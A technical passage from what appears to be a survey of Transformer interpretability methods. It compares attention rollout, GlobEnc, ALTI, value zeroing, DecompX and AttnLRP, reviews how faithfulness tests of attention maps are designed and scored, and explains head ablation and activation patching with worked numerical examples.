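The output of the attention block, including the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it, can be split into one vector per input position. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned weights. If the divisor is fixed at the value the model used, each vector can be normalised separately, and the results still add up to the output, apart from a learned constant. The mixing ratio is the length of the sum of the vectors from other positions, divided by that length plus the length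 of the vector from the position itself. If these lengths are 1 and 4, the ratio is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

The table shows the average ratio, in percent, as the calculation takes in more of the block.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and a fixed half for the residual (rollout) | 48.6 | 47.9 |
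| Weighted vectors and the actual residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout therefore assumes more than twice as much mixing as there is. The error from using a fixed 50% also varies by position, because the ratio in BERT-Base ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio is higher for masked words (19% to 30%) than for tokens in general (15% to 20%), which makes sense because BERT has to predict a masked word from its context.

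Kobayashi and colleagues give several reasons for the low average. The value matrices and output projection tend to shrink vectors in the larger models, heads assign large attention weights to short vectors, and the learned weights in layer normalisation reduce the attention part further.

Small differences per layer compound over many layers. If a position keeps 51.4% of its content in each of 12 layers, as under rollout, the share that never leaves the position is 0.514¹² = 0.03%. If it keeps 81.2%, the share is 8%.

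In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object to the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves its tokens. The residual connection carries up a vector that already contains context from the layers below, so keeping that vector isn't the same as keeping the original word. The 8% illustrates their point, because the other 92% has crossed between positions at least once. The mixing ratio is a reasonable measure of what one attention block changes, but not of how much context a vector contains.

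### Multiplying measured contributions

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaces attention weights with these measured contributions and then multiplies them across layers, as rollout does. The contributions already include the residual connection, so GlobEnc doesn't add an identity matrix. It also includes the second layer normalisation, which comes after the feed-forward block, but leaves out the feed-forward block's own output, because that block is nonlinear and its output can't be split exactly into one part per token.

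Modarressi and colleagues added the components one at a time to see which ones matter, and compared the resulting token scores with the commonly used gradient × input scores. The table shows the average rank correlation for BERT on sentiment (SST-2), entailment (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| What they multiplied through the layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
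| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weighted vectors, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weighted vectors, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both layer normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Value vectors and the actual residual account for nearly all of the improvement. Including more of the network does not always make the calculation more accurate, and adding the first layer normalisation without the second ruins the result. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have a few extreme learned weights, which work in opposite directions. They suspect that the two normalisations partly cancel, so a method that includes only one distorts the contributions. This casts some doubt on the 18.8% mixing ratio, which was calculated with only the first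 normalisation, but the figure without it, 22.3%, is still far below half.

GlobEnc is fast. On one graphics card, computing the maps of all the variants for 256 sentences took 5 seconds, compared with about two hours for a gradient-based method that also scores every pair of positions. Its weak point is that it was evaluated by its agreement with gradients, which doesn't show that either score is right.

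### Length and direction

A vector's length doesn't indicate its direction, so lengths can't show whether two contributions reinforce each other or cancel. Suppose only tokens a, b and c contribute to a position, adding the vectors (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is (1, 2). The lengths of a's and b's contributions add up to 5, but their sum, (1, 0), has length 1. The table compares four ways to score the tokens, and the rest of this section explains three of them.

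| Token | Contribution | Length | ALTI | Value zeroing | Effect on a logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0.68 | +3 |
| b | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | −2 |
| c | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0.55 | +1 |

By length, b and c are equally important, although b partly cancels a while c supplies the whole second entry of the output.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI, which scores a contribution by how close it is to the output. ALTI measures closeness by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Ordinary length squares the entries, so the few very large entries in these models' vectors would dominate it.

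In the example, the output has a Manhattan length of 1 + 2 = 3. Its distances from the three contributions are 4, 5 and 1. ALTI subtracts each distance from 3 and sets negative results to 0, which gives 0, 0 and 2. It then divides each result by their sum, so token c gets a score of 1 and the other two tokens get 0. The scores of each layer form a matrix, and ALTI multiplies these matrices across layers.

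ALTI accounts for the value vectors, the residual connection and the first layer normalisation, but not the feed-forward block or the second normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa by removing the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those, and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They report that ALTI beat gradient-based methods on every dataset, by a small margin on short sentences and a clear one on long reviews from IMDb and Yelp.

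A token can score 0 under ALTI and still affect the output. In the example, a scores 0, but removing it would change the output from (1, 2) to (−2, 2). ALTI measures how closely each contribution resembles the result, and a large contribution that another one offsets may not resemble it at all.

### Removing one value vector

Value zeroing, proposed by Mohebbi and colleagues, measures such changes directly. It sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads of a layer, runs the rest of the layer, and compares the new output at each position with the original. The score is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the outputs point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. In the example, removing token a changes the output's direction the most (0.68) and removing token b changes it the least (0.13).

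The queries and keys don't change, so the attention weights stay the same. If the token were deleted, the softmax would redistribute its attention weight among the other tokens, and the result would mix the effect of losing the token's value vector with the effect of changing the weights. The calculation runs the real layer, so it includes the feed-forward block and both normalisations without approximating them.

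The method requires more computation. Each run of a layer gives the effect of one token on all positions, so scoring a 20-token sentence in every layer takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs of the model, and a 1,000-token text takes about as much as 1,000 runs.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences with one hidden word whose form depends on one other word, the cue. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases, so it must have used the cues. In all layers, value zeroing gave the cues a larger share of the score than the other measures of mixing did. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

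However, the cue need not score highly in every layer, because by the upper layers another position may hold its information, as the position of "good" held "not" in the earlier example. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier to predict, from the vector at the hidden word, whether that word should be singular or plural. Value zeroing tended to give the cue a high score in the layers where the classifier did well. The rank correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for vector lengths and 0.10 for raw attention. With only 12 layers to rank, the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 is weak evidence that value zeroing matches the classifier better than vector lengths do.

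They also combined the layers by rollout and compared the results with blank-out scores. For the fine-tuned BERT, the rank correlations were:

- value zeroing: 0.31
- ALTI: 0.19
- vector lengths alone: 0.14
- raw attention: −0.07
- GlobEnc: −0.09

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it is still low. GlobEnc's result is the most surprising, because its correlation with gradients was over 0.7 on other tasks. The two studies used different tasks and different standards of comparison, so the cause isn't clear, but a high correlation with gradients evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with blank-out.

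### Keeping the vectors separate

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce every contribution to a single number before they combine the layers, and Mohebbi and colleagues do the same when they score the whole model. A single number can't show that a contribution in layer 5 will cancel one in layer 6. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping the vectors. It represents the vector at each position as a sum with one part for every input token, and passes each part through the whole network separately.

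With the attention weights fixed, attention only multiplies vectors by matrices and adds them, so the parts go through it unchanged in their sum. Two steps need a decision:

- The model adds learned constants, called biases, which don't belong to any token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens according to how strongly their parts align with it. Leaving the biases out would be simpler, but the parts would no longer add up to the model's output.
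- The feed-forward block applies a curved function to each of its internal numbers. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line through zero and the point the model actually reached. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a number and the function turns their sum of 2 into 1.95, the slope is 0.977 and the parts become 2.93 and −0.98.

After the last layer, DecompX passes the parts through the classifier, which gives every token a positive or negative share of each logit. In the example with a, b and c, suppose a logit equals the first entry of the output plus half the second. The logit is then 1 + 1 = 2, and a, b and c contribute +3, −2 and +1 to it. Unlike ALTI, DecompX shows that a supports the class most and that b counts against it.

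Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX outperformed gradient-based methods, GlobEnc and ALTI in faithfulness tests on several datasets. It needs more computation than those methods because it passes n parts through the feed-forward block for each position in a text of n tokens.

DecompX's straight-line approximation of the activation function can hide a token's effect. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −4, and the function turns every negative number into 0. The sum is −1, so the output and the line's slope are both 0, and DecompX assigns 0 to each token. Without the second token, the output would have been 3. DecompX misses this effect because it divides up the output the model produced and doesn't calculate what the model would have produced from different input.

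Treating the attention weights as fixed causes a similar gap. A word such as "not" may affect the output mainly by changing where other positions attend, through their queries and keys. DecompX does not attribute this effect to the word, and neither do GlobEnc, ALTI or value zeroing in the layer where it happens.

### Relevance rules for attention and normalisation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can take this route into account because it works backwards through every operation, including the softmax. Sarpong and Commey classify LRP by its conservation rule, which specifies the quantity it must preserve through the network. They note that for networks with only simple activation functions and no biases, a basic version of LRP gives the same result as gradient × input. The choice of rules therefore matters most for operations that such networks lack, several of which are found in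 Transformers.

Chefer and colleagues kept only positive contributions and rescaled the totals. In 2024, Reduan Achtibat and others introduced AttnLRP, which keeps the signs and applies a separate rule to each operation.

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values of 4 and −4, so its output is 3 − 1 = 2. If the output has a relevance of 2, the two products receive 3 and −1. AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between its weight and its value, so the weights get 1.5 and −0.5, and the values get the same. The four shares still add up to 2.

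**Softmax.** A score xᵢ with the attention weight sᵢ receives

xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × R)

where Rᵢ is the relevance of its weight and R the total for all the weights. Scores of 1.10 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, so the first score gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75) ≈ 0.82 and the second gets 0. The missing 0.18 goes to a constant, because the softmax produces weights even when all scores are 0. The rule thus doesn't pass on the full total here.

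**Layer normalisation.** AttnLRP passes the relevance of each entry straight through.

Under the softmax rule, adding 1 to both scores changes how relevance is divided between them, even though it has no effect on the attention weights or the model's output. The scores receive about 1.57 and −0.75 instead of 0.82 and 0. Conservation alone can't determine which division is right, because many divisions have the same total.

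AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and it doesn't require a separate vector for every pair of tokens. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful explanations than competing methods on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5, and on Vision Transformers.

### From small encoders to larger models

Apart from AttnLRP, these methods were originally tested on much smaller models, mostly encoders such as BERT. ALTI has been used most widely beyond those tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) reports that an extension, ALTI+, traces the contributions of both the source text and the words already translated, and that other researchers have used it to detect and reduce hallucinations in translations. Tufanov and colleagues ran the LM Transparency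 Tool, which also scores contributions by their closeness to the result, on much larger models than BERT. This shows that the calculation is feasible at that size, but not that its scores are accurate.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested value zeroing on two translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. They fed maps computed from these models into the attention of a smaller, untrained model, assuming that better explanations would help it more. Value zeroing, raw attention and one gradient-based method consistently produced the largest improvements in the smaller model's translations from German, French and Arabic into English.

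Raw attention's success here doesn't show that it is a good explanation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the most useful maps were those that another Transformer could most easily learn to reproduce, and attention maps were the easiest. They also computed the maps with the finished translation available, so a map could give the smaller model information about the words it had to produce. They describe this as an idealised setting for comparing methods.

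Newer Transformer designs also require changes to the methods. The feed-forward blocks of Llama models multiply two branches together. DecompX's straight-line approximation covers only one branch, but AttnLRP can apply its rule for products. Gated attention heads are easier to handle, because the contribution vector can be multiplied by the gate before its length is measured.

All the language models named here date from 2023 or earlier.

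## How faithful are the maps when tested?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who introduced a method and chose the models, data and scoring used to test it. Since 2025, other teams have compared raw attention, rollout and gradient-based maps in their own tests. Their results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

### What each test can show

Deletion and insertion tests show whether a model's output depends on the highest-scoring parts of an input, at least for one way of removing them. A deletion score means little without a random baseline, because some models lose confidence quickly no matter which parts are removed.

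To measure faithfulness correlation, the tester replaces random sets of pixels, one set at a time, and records how far the output falls each time. The tester then correlates these falls with the map's total score for each set. If three sets have totals of 5, 3 and 1 and the output falls by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.98. This method tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

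A stability test changes the input slightly and measures how much the map changes. If the map changes a lot while the prediction stays the same, the map is a poor guide to the prediction. Stability alone doesn't make a map useful, though, because a map that is identical for every picture would be perfectly stable.

Randomisation tests replace the model's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. A map that does change passes the test, but this rules out only the worst failures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites work by Julius Adebayo and others, who found that some methods respond little to the model's weights or to the labels.

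In a deep decoder, rollout might well fail a test of whether heatmaps differ between trained and untrained models. It gives the first token nearly the whole score when attention is uniform, as it roughly is in an untrained model, and also when there are strong attention sinks, as in many trained models. The two heatmaps would therefore look almost the same.

Comparisons with human annotations measure plausibility for text and localisation for pictures, not whether the model used what the map highlights.

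### The filler can decide the result

A deletion test on an image has to replace the removed pixels with something. A photograph with black squares in it looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed.

Sara Hooker and others tried to avoid this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from the pictures and then retraining the model on them. Several methods did little better than ranking the pixels at random. Retraining makes the damaged pictures familiar, but it also produces a new model, which may rely on different evidence than the original model the map was meant to explain.

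*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026) compares four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. The model classifies each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. A Vision Transformer processes each slice, and a second Transformer combines the results. The table shows the model's average confidence as patches are deleted, measured on 116 test scans, where lower is better. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by their gradients without multiplying them across layers.

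| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method does noticeably better than a random order. All the scores are close to one third, roughly what one would expect from a three-class model that had stopped responding to the scan. The black and white values are far outside the range in the test scans.

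Attention masking stops other positions from attending to the removed patch, so it needs no filler. It separates the methods most clearly from the random order, and the paper describes it as the most principled option. It isn't neutral either, because the softmax divides the blocked patch's share of attention among the remaining patches.

The paper concludes that the ranking depends strongly on the filler, but the table is better evidence that a bad filler can hide the differences between methods. Although the two best methods swap places, they never differ by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap.

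Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a much larger change. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers from small maps in which each pixel stands for background, a working chip or a defective one. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small Vision Transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three: Swin-Tiny, a Transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and the convolutional networks ResNet18 and DenseNet121. The table shows deletion scores with two fillers.

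| Model and method | Blur | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.693 | 0.221 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.700 | 0.440 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.559 | 0.486 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.681 | 0.544 |

Rollout is far ahead when pixels are replaced with zeros, but third when they are blurred. Zero is the background value on these maps, so it erases a defect completely. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and a compact cluster of defects can leave a smudge that the model still recognises. Jia and colleagues suggest that this penalises rollout, whose highlights here are small and sharp.

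Zeros are the better filler for this task because they already occur in ordinary wafer maps, but they can still create impossible wafers with holes in the middle, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The table also compares four different models, so some of the change may come from how each network is affected by blurred input.

### Three kinds of map on the same model

Comparing the methods themselves requires applying them to the same model, which Jia and colleagues did with ViT-Tiny on the wafer maps, using zeros as the filler. Over three training runs, rollout had a deletion score of 0.211 and raw attention in the last layer had 0.367. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random order (0.480 in one run).

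The gap between rollout and raw attention suggests that combining the layers helped a good deal. The Grad-CAM result is harder to interpret. In the only example shown, Grad-CAM's map for ViT-Tiny is blank, which the paper describes as expected for a network without convolutions. A blank map ranks all pixels equally, so using it to decide which pixels to remove first amounts to removing them in an arbitrary order.

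As explained earlier, Grad-CAM gives every patch a zero when applied at the very end of a ViT. *Does Explainability Transfer?* gets usable maps by applying it at the input to the last layer instead. The score of 0.492 may therefore reflect where Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, so it's weak evidence that rollout is the better method.

A repeat of the test used MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, some with defects. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and only had to tell good items from defective ones. Rollout on ViT-Tiny now had the worst deletion score of the four pairs, 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on ResNet18, 0.509 on Swin-Tiny and 0.671 on DenseNet121. Raw attention on ViT-Tiny was worse still, at 0.857.

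This reversal again comes from comparing different models. ViT-Tiny also had the lowest balanced accuracy, 87% compared with 92% to 94% for the others, and the test used only one training run per network. Jia and colleagues think that attention learned on ImageNet may fit the new task poorly.

The filler is another possible explanation. All 200 test photographs show defective items, and a flat patch in a picture of leather may itself look like a defect. The model could then remain confident that the item is defective after the real defect has been removed. This would fit the deletion scores above 0.9 that some maps received on this dataset.

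Those scores came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives high scores to the parts that are visible when the network is confident. On the wafer maps, RISE beat every other method, with deletion scores between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks. It has an advantage on the deletion test because it sets pixels to zero and measures the network's confidence, which is nearly what the test does.

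On MVTec AD, RISE scored 0.656 on ViT-Tiny (lower is better), beating rollout. When Jia and colleagues used finer masks on 50 of the pictures, RISE's score rose to 0.989, much worse than rollout's. RISE can be a useful comparison, but it can't be treated as the truth because its results depend on its settings.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, is the only one of these to test raw attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention on a single model. It also tests whether gradient methods do well only because they explain a particular class, by averaging each gradient-based map over the three classes so that the map is the same for all of them. The table shows the results with attention masking.

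| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Rollout does no better than raw attention here. Before averaging, both gradient methods do clearly better than either. After averaging, gradient rollout matches plain rollout on deletion, and Grad-CAM does worse. Class information seems to account for most of the gradient methods' advantage. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which count evidence against a class as evidence for it, and this may explain some of the loss.

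The lead is still an advantage for anyone who wants to know why the model chose "malignant", but it doesn't show that gradients are better at tracing information through the layers.

The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. A faithful map should reflect a model whether it is good or poor, but the ranking might differ for a stronger model. The paper gives two deletion scores for one version of GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, though neither would rank it near the top.

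### Stable but nearly flat

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) tests 13 methods on eight image models, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It applies rollout and AttnLRP only to ViT-B/16, because the other models lack a [CLS] token that attends to all patches, which rollout needs, and AttnLRP has no published rules for their kinds of attention. The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16.

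| Method | Instability (lower is better) | Concentration | Peak inside the object's box | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.64 | −0.023 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.692 | 0.83 | −0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | 0.706 | 0.93 | −0.001 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.023 | 0.73 | −0.006 |
| Plain gradients | 2.692 | 0.640 | 0.65 | −0.027 |

Of the 13 methods, rollout produces the most stable maps, but they are nearly flat, so they contain little that could change. Their highest point falls inside the box around the object in 64% of pictures. A random point does so in 61%, because the boxes cover more than half of the average picture.

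Jia and colleagues found an even clearer case of maps that were stable but not faithful. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 highlighted much the same region whatever the wafer looked like. Its stability score was 0.891, compared with 0.845 for rollout on ViT-Tiny, yet removing pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them worked no better than removing them at random.

No method does well on the faithfulness correlation test. Rollout scores −0.023, and the averages across all methods and models range only from −0.072 to 0.085. For each picture, the test replaced a set of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the total, and repeated this 20 times. Each set is probably too small and scattered to affect the prediction much.

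The scores for individual pictures also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would vary by the same amount (1/√19 ≈ 0.23), so a single picture's score can't be distinguished from chance. A test on the 11 methods that work on all eight models found no consistent difference between them (p = 0.57). Rollout's low score is therefore not evidence that it is worse than the other methods.

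On a related measure, which removes 448 pixels at each step, rollout scored lowest of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16 (−0.120) and RISE scored highest (0.089). This measure is also unreliable. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on a convolutional network but −0.093 on one of the Transformers, and the differences between methods were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

The benchmark also handicaps some methods by taking the absolute value of every score during preparation. AttnLRP and the plain gradient methods therefore lose the distinction between evidence for the class and evidence against it. Rollout is unaffected because its scores are never negative.

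### Highlighting the right region

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM and rollout on a network that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. The network is mostly convolutional, with six Transformer layers in the middle. Grad-CAM put 87.1% of its total score inside the experts' outline of the wound, compared with 10.2% for rollout.

Rollout nevertheless did slightly better on faithfulness. Asare and colleagues subtracted each map's deletion score from its insertion score, so that higher is better. The average over 200 pictures was −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small, at 0.15 standard deviations. They don't report a score for a random order, so it isn't clear whether either map is good.

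Another of their experiments casts doubt on what rollout shows here. When they retrained the network without its Transformer layers, its outlines were just as accurate (an overlap score of 0.808, compared with 0.804 for the full network). Rollout describes attention only in these layers, which the task doesn't seem to need. The full network may still use them, so the result doesn't show that the map is wrong, but the map may leave out most of what determines the outline.

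On MVTec AD, by contrast, rollout had the worst deletion score for faithfulness of the four method and network pairs, but it localised the marked defects best. Its overlap with them was 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks.

In the MRI study's malignant example, every class-specific map highlights the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores range from 0.336 to more than 0.44. A doctor who checked only whether the map covered the lesion would have no reason to prefer one method over another.

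### Maps as hints for a translation model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested the maps differently, by feeding maps from a trained translation model into the attention of an untrained student model. The table shows the student's German-to-English BLEU scores when they multiplied its encoder's attention scores by maps from each of two teacher models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART.

| Map | From Marian-MT | From mBART |
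|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Raw attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Plain gradients | 33.8 | 28.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

Random maps lowered the score to 23.0, so the better maps helped the student through their content, not just by adding input. The methods ranked similarly when the student had to reproduce Marian-MT's own translation instead of a human one, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Raw attention raised the score from 54.6 to 75.4, value zeroing to 74.2 and plain gradients to 66.6.

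Whether raw attention helps the student depends on how the map is combined with the student's scores. With mBART as the teacher, adding the map to the scores, averaging the two or replacing the scores with the map all made the student perform slightly worse than with no map. mBART gives the last source token a high weight for every translated word, much like an attention sink. Multiplying the scores by the map appears to be less affected by this.

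The result also depends on where the attention is fed in. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues fed Marian-MT's attention into the connection between decoder and encoder instead, the German-to-English score fell with all four ways of combining the numbers, in one case from 25.8 to 15.7. They suggest that the map no longer fits once the student chooses a word that differs from the reference translation.

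The comparison also averages raw attention and value zeroing over the layers but takes most of the gradient maps from the first layer. Among the gradient methods, the only one taken from the last encoder layer did best, so the choice of layer may explain part of the gap.

Maps that another Transformer could reproduce more easily also tended to be more useful to the student. Across methods, that Transformer's success at finding the three highest scores for each translated word correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. The ranking may therefore reflect how easy the maps are to use more than how faithful they are to the teacher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues didn't test rollout.

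### Does any ranking survive?

No ranking of the methods holds across all these tests. Rollout beat last-layer raw attention on both of Jia and colleagues' datasets and matched it on the MRI scans. In Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's earlier tests on text, rollout did worse than raw attention on four of five collections. Multiplying attention across layers, as rollout does, evidently helps in some cases but not in others.

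The evidence for gradient methods is stronger where several classes compete. They beat rollout on the MRI scans and in Chefer and colleagues' ImageNet tests, and the averaging experiment provides a good explanation. The wafer maps are the main exception among the single-model comparisons, but that result is doubtful because the Grad-CAM map was blank.

Even this advantage depends on the model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that Grad-CAM's highest point lands inside the object's box in 98% of pictures on a convolutional network, but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. When methods were ranked by this measure on each model, the average correlation between models' rankings was just 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

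A published ranking is therefore a poor substitute for testing the methods on the model in question. The test should include a random order and at least two fillers, because a method that wins with only one filler may be winning because of that filler.

### Language models and human users

All five studies use image or translation models, so their rankings may not carry over to large language models. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2 and Mixtral, but they did so in the paper that introduced the method.

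Deletion tests on a decoder can overrate rollout. Rollout usually ranks the first token highest, and Barbero and colleagues found that removing that token can badly damage a model. A deletion test that follows rollout's order would remove this token first, the model's confidence would probably collapse, and rollout would get an excellent score even if it had identified no relevant words. Keeping the first token in place for every method avoids this.

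Tests with people instead measure whether a map helps someone understand the model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe a design by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in which participants predict a model's output, first without explanations and then with them. If the explanations help, the predictions should become more accurate. A third condition with random highlights would show whether people benefit from the content of an attention map or only from practice and closer reading.

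People's opinions of a map are weaker evidence than how well they can predict the model's output with it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites a study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful, but people can trust a misleading map. In a study by Pruthi and colleagues, three students rated manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as ordinary ones. None of the five studies measured whether people with a map were better at predicting the model's output or correcting its mistakes.

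## How can one test whether an attention head causes an output?

Researchers test a particular head by changing it, running the rest of the model as usual and measuring how the output changes. Deleting parts of the input shows whether the output depends on them, but not which part of the model carried their information.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this with unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

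### Switching a head off

Ablation replaces a head's output with something that carries no information about the current input. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input chosen at random.

The choice matters because later parts of the model may depend on a head's usual output. For example, a head might output a single number, usually about 5, and a later component might subtract 5 and pass on the result.

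| Replacement | Head's output | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Average | 5 | 0 |
| Output on another input | 4 | −1 |

Zero ablation can give the model a value that the head might never produce in normal use. The model may then fail because the value is strange, not because it lacks the head's information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead. Resampling avoids strange values by using the head's output on another input, but this brings in information from that input, so the test needs many repetitions.

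An average also depends on which inputs are used to compute it. In every sentence of the Mary and John task, one name occurs twice. An average over these sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, so a head that detects repetition would wrongly seem useless. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three different names.

### Activation patching

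Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One run uses a clean input, and the other uses an altered input with a different correct answer. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 on the clean input and −1 on the altered input. A researcher runs the model on the altered input again, but replaces one head's output with its output from the clean run. If the difference rises to 1, the patching score is

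(1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

Patching the head restores half of the effect. A score of 0 would mean the patch changes nothing, and a score of 1 would mean it completely restores the clean result. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

The scores of different heads can add up to more than 1, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a head produces half of the effect. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, patching either head's clean output into the altered run restores the whole effect, so both heads score 1. Patching one head's altered output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still produces the right answer.

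Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs. Both sentences should end with a name, so a head that causes the model to produce any name, rather than a particular one, would score about 0.

### Patching the pattern or the values

A head's output depends on its attention weights and its value vectors, and one can patch either alone. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the values are single numbers:

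| Weights from | Values from | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered run | Altered run | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 | 1 |
| Clean run | Altered run | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 | 1.6 |
| Altered run | Clean run | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 | 2.5 |
| Clean run | Clean run | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 | 4 |

Patching the weights alone restores 0.6 out of the difference of 3, and patching the values alone restores 1.5. The remaining 0.9 appears only when both change together. An attention map shows the change in weight from 0.5 to 0.8, which alone accounts for a fifth of the difference.

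To test what an attention map shows, one should therefore patch the attention weights and leave the values unchanged. Timkey and Linzen tested grammar heads this way, forcing them to attend to "bed" without changing the values at that word.

### A head found by eye

In Vig's BertViz example, a GPT-2 head seemed to link "She" to the nurse and "He" to the doctor, but the example did not show whether such heads affect what the model writes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by changing only the attention weights.

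One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The ending "was caring" suits the nurse, and "was screaming" suits the farmer. They divided the probability of "was screaming" by that of "was caring", then changed "she" to "he" and measured the relative increase in this ratio, which is the total effect.

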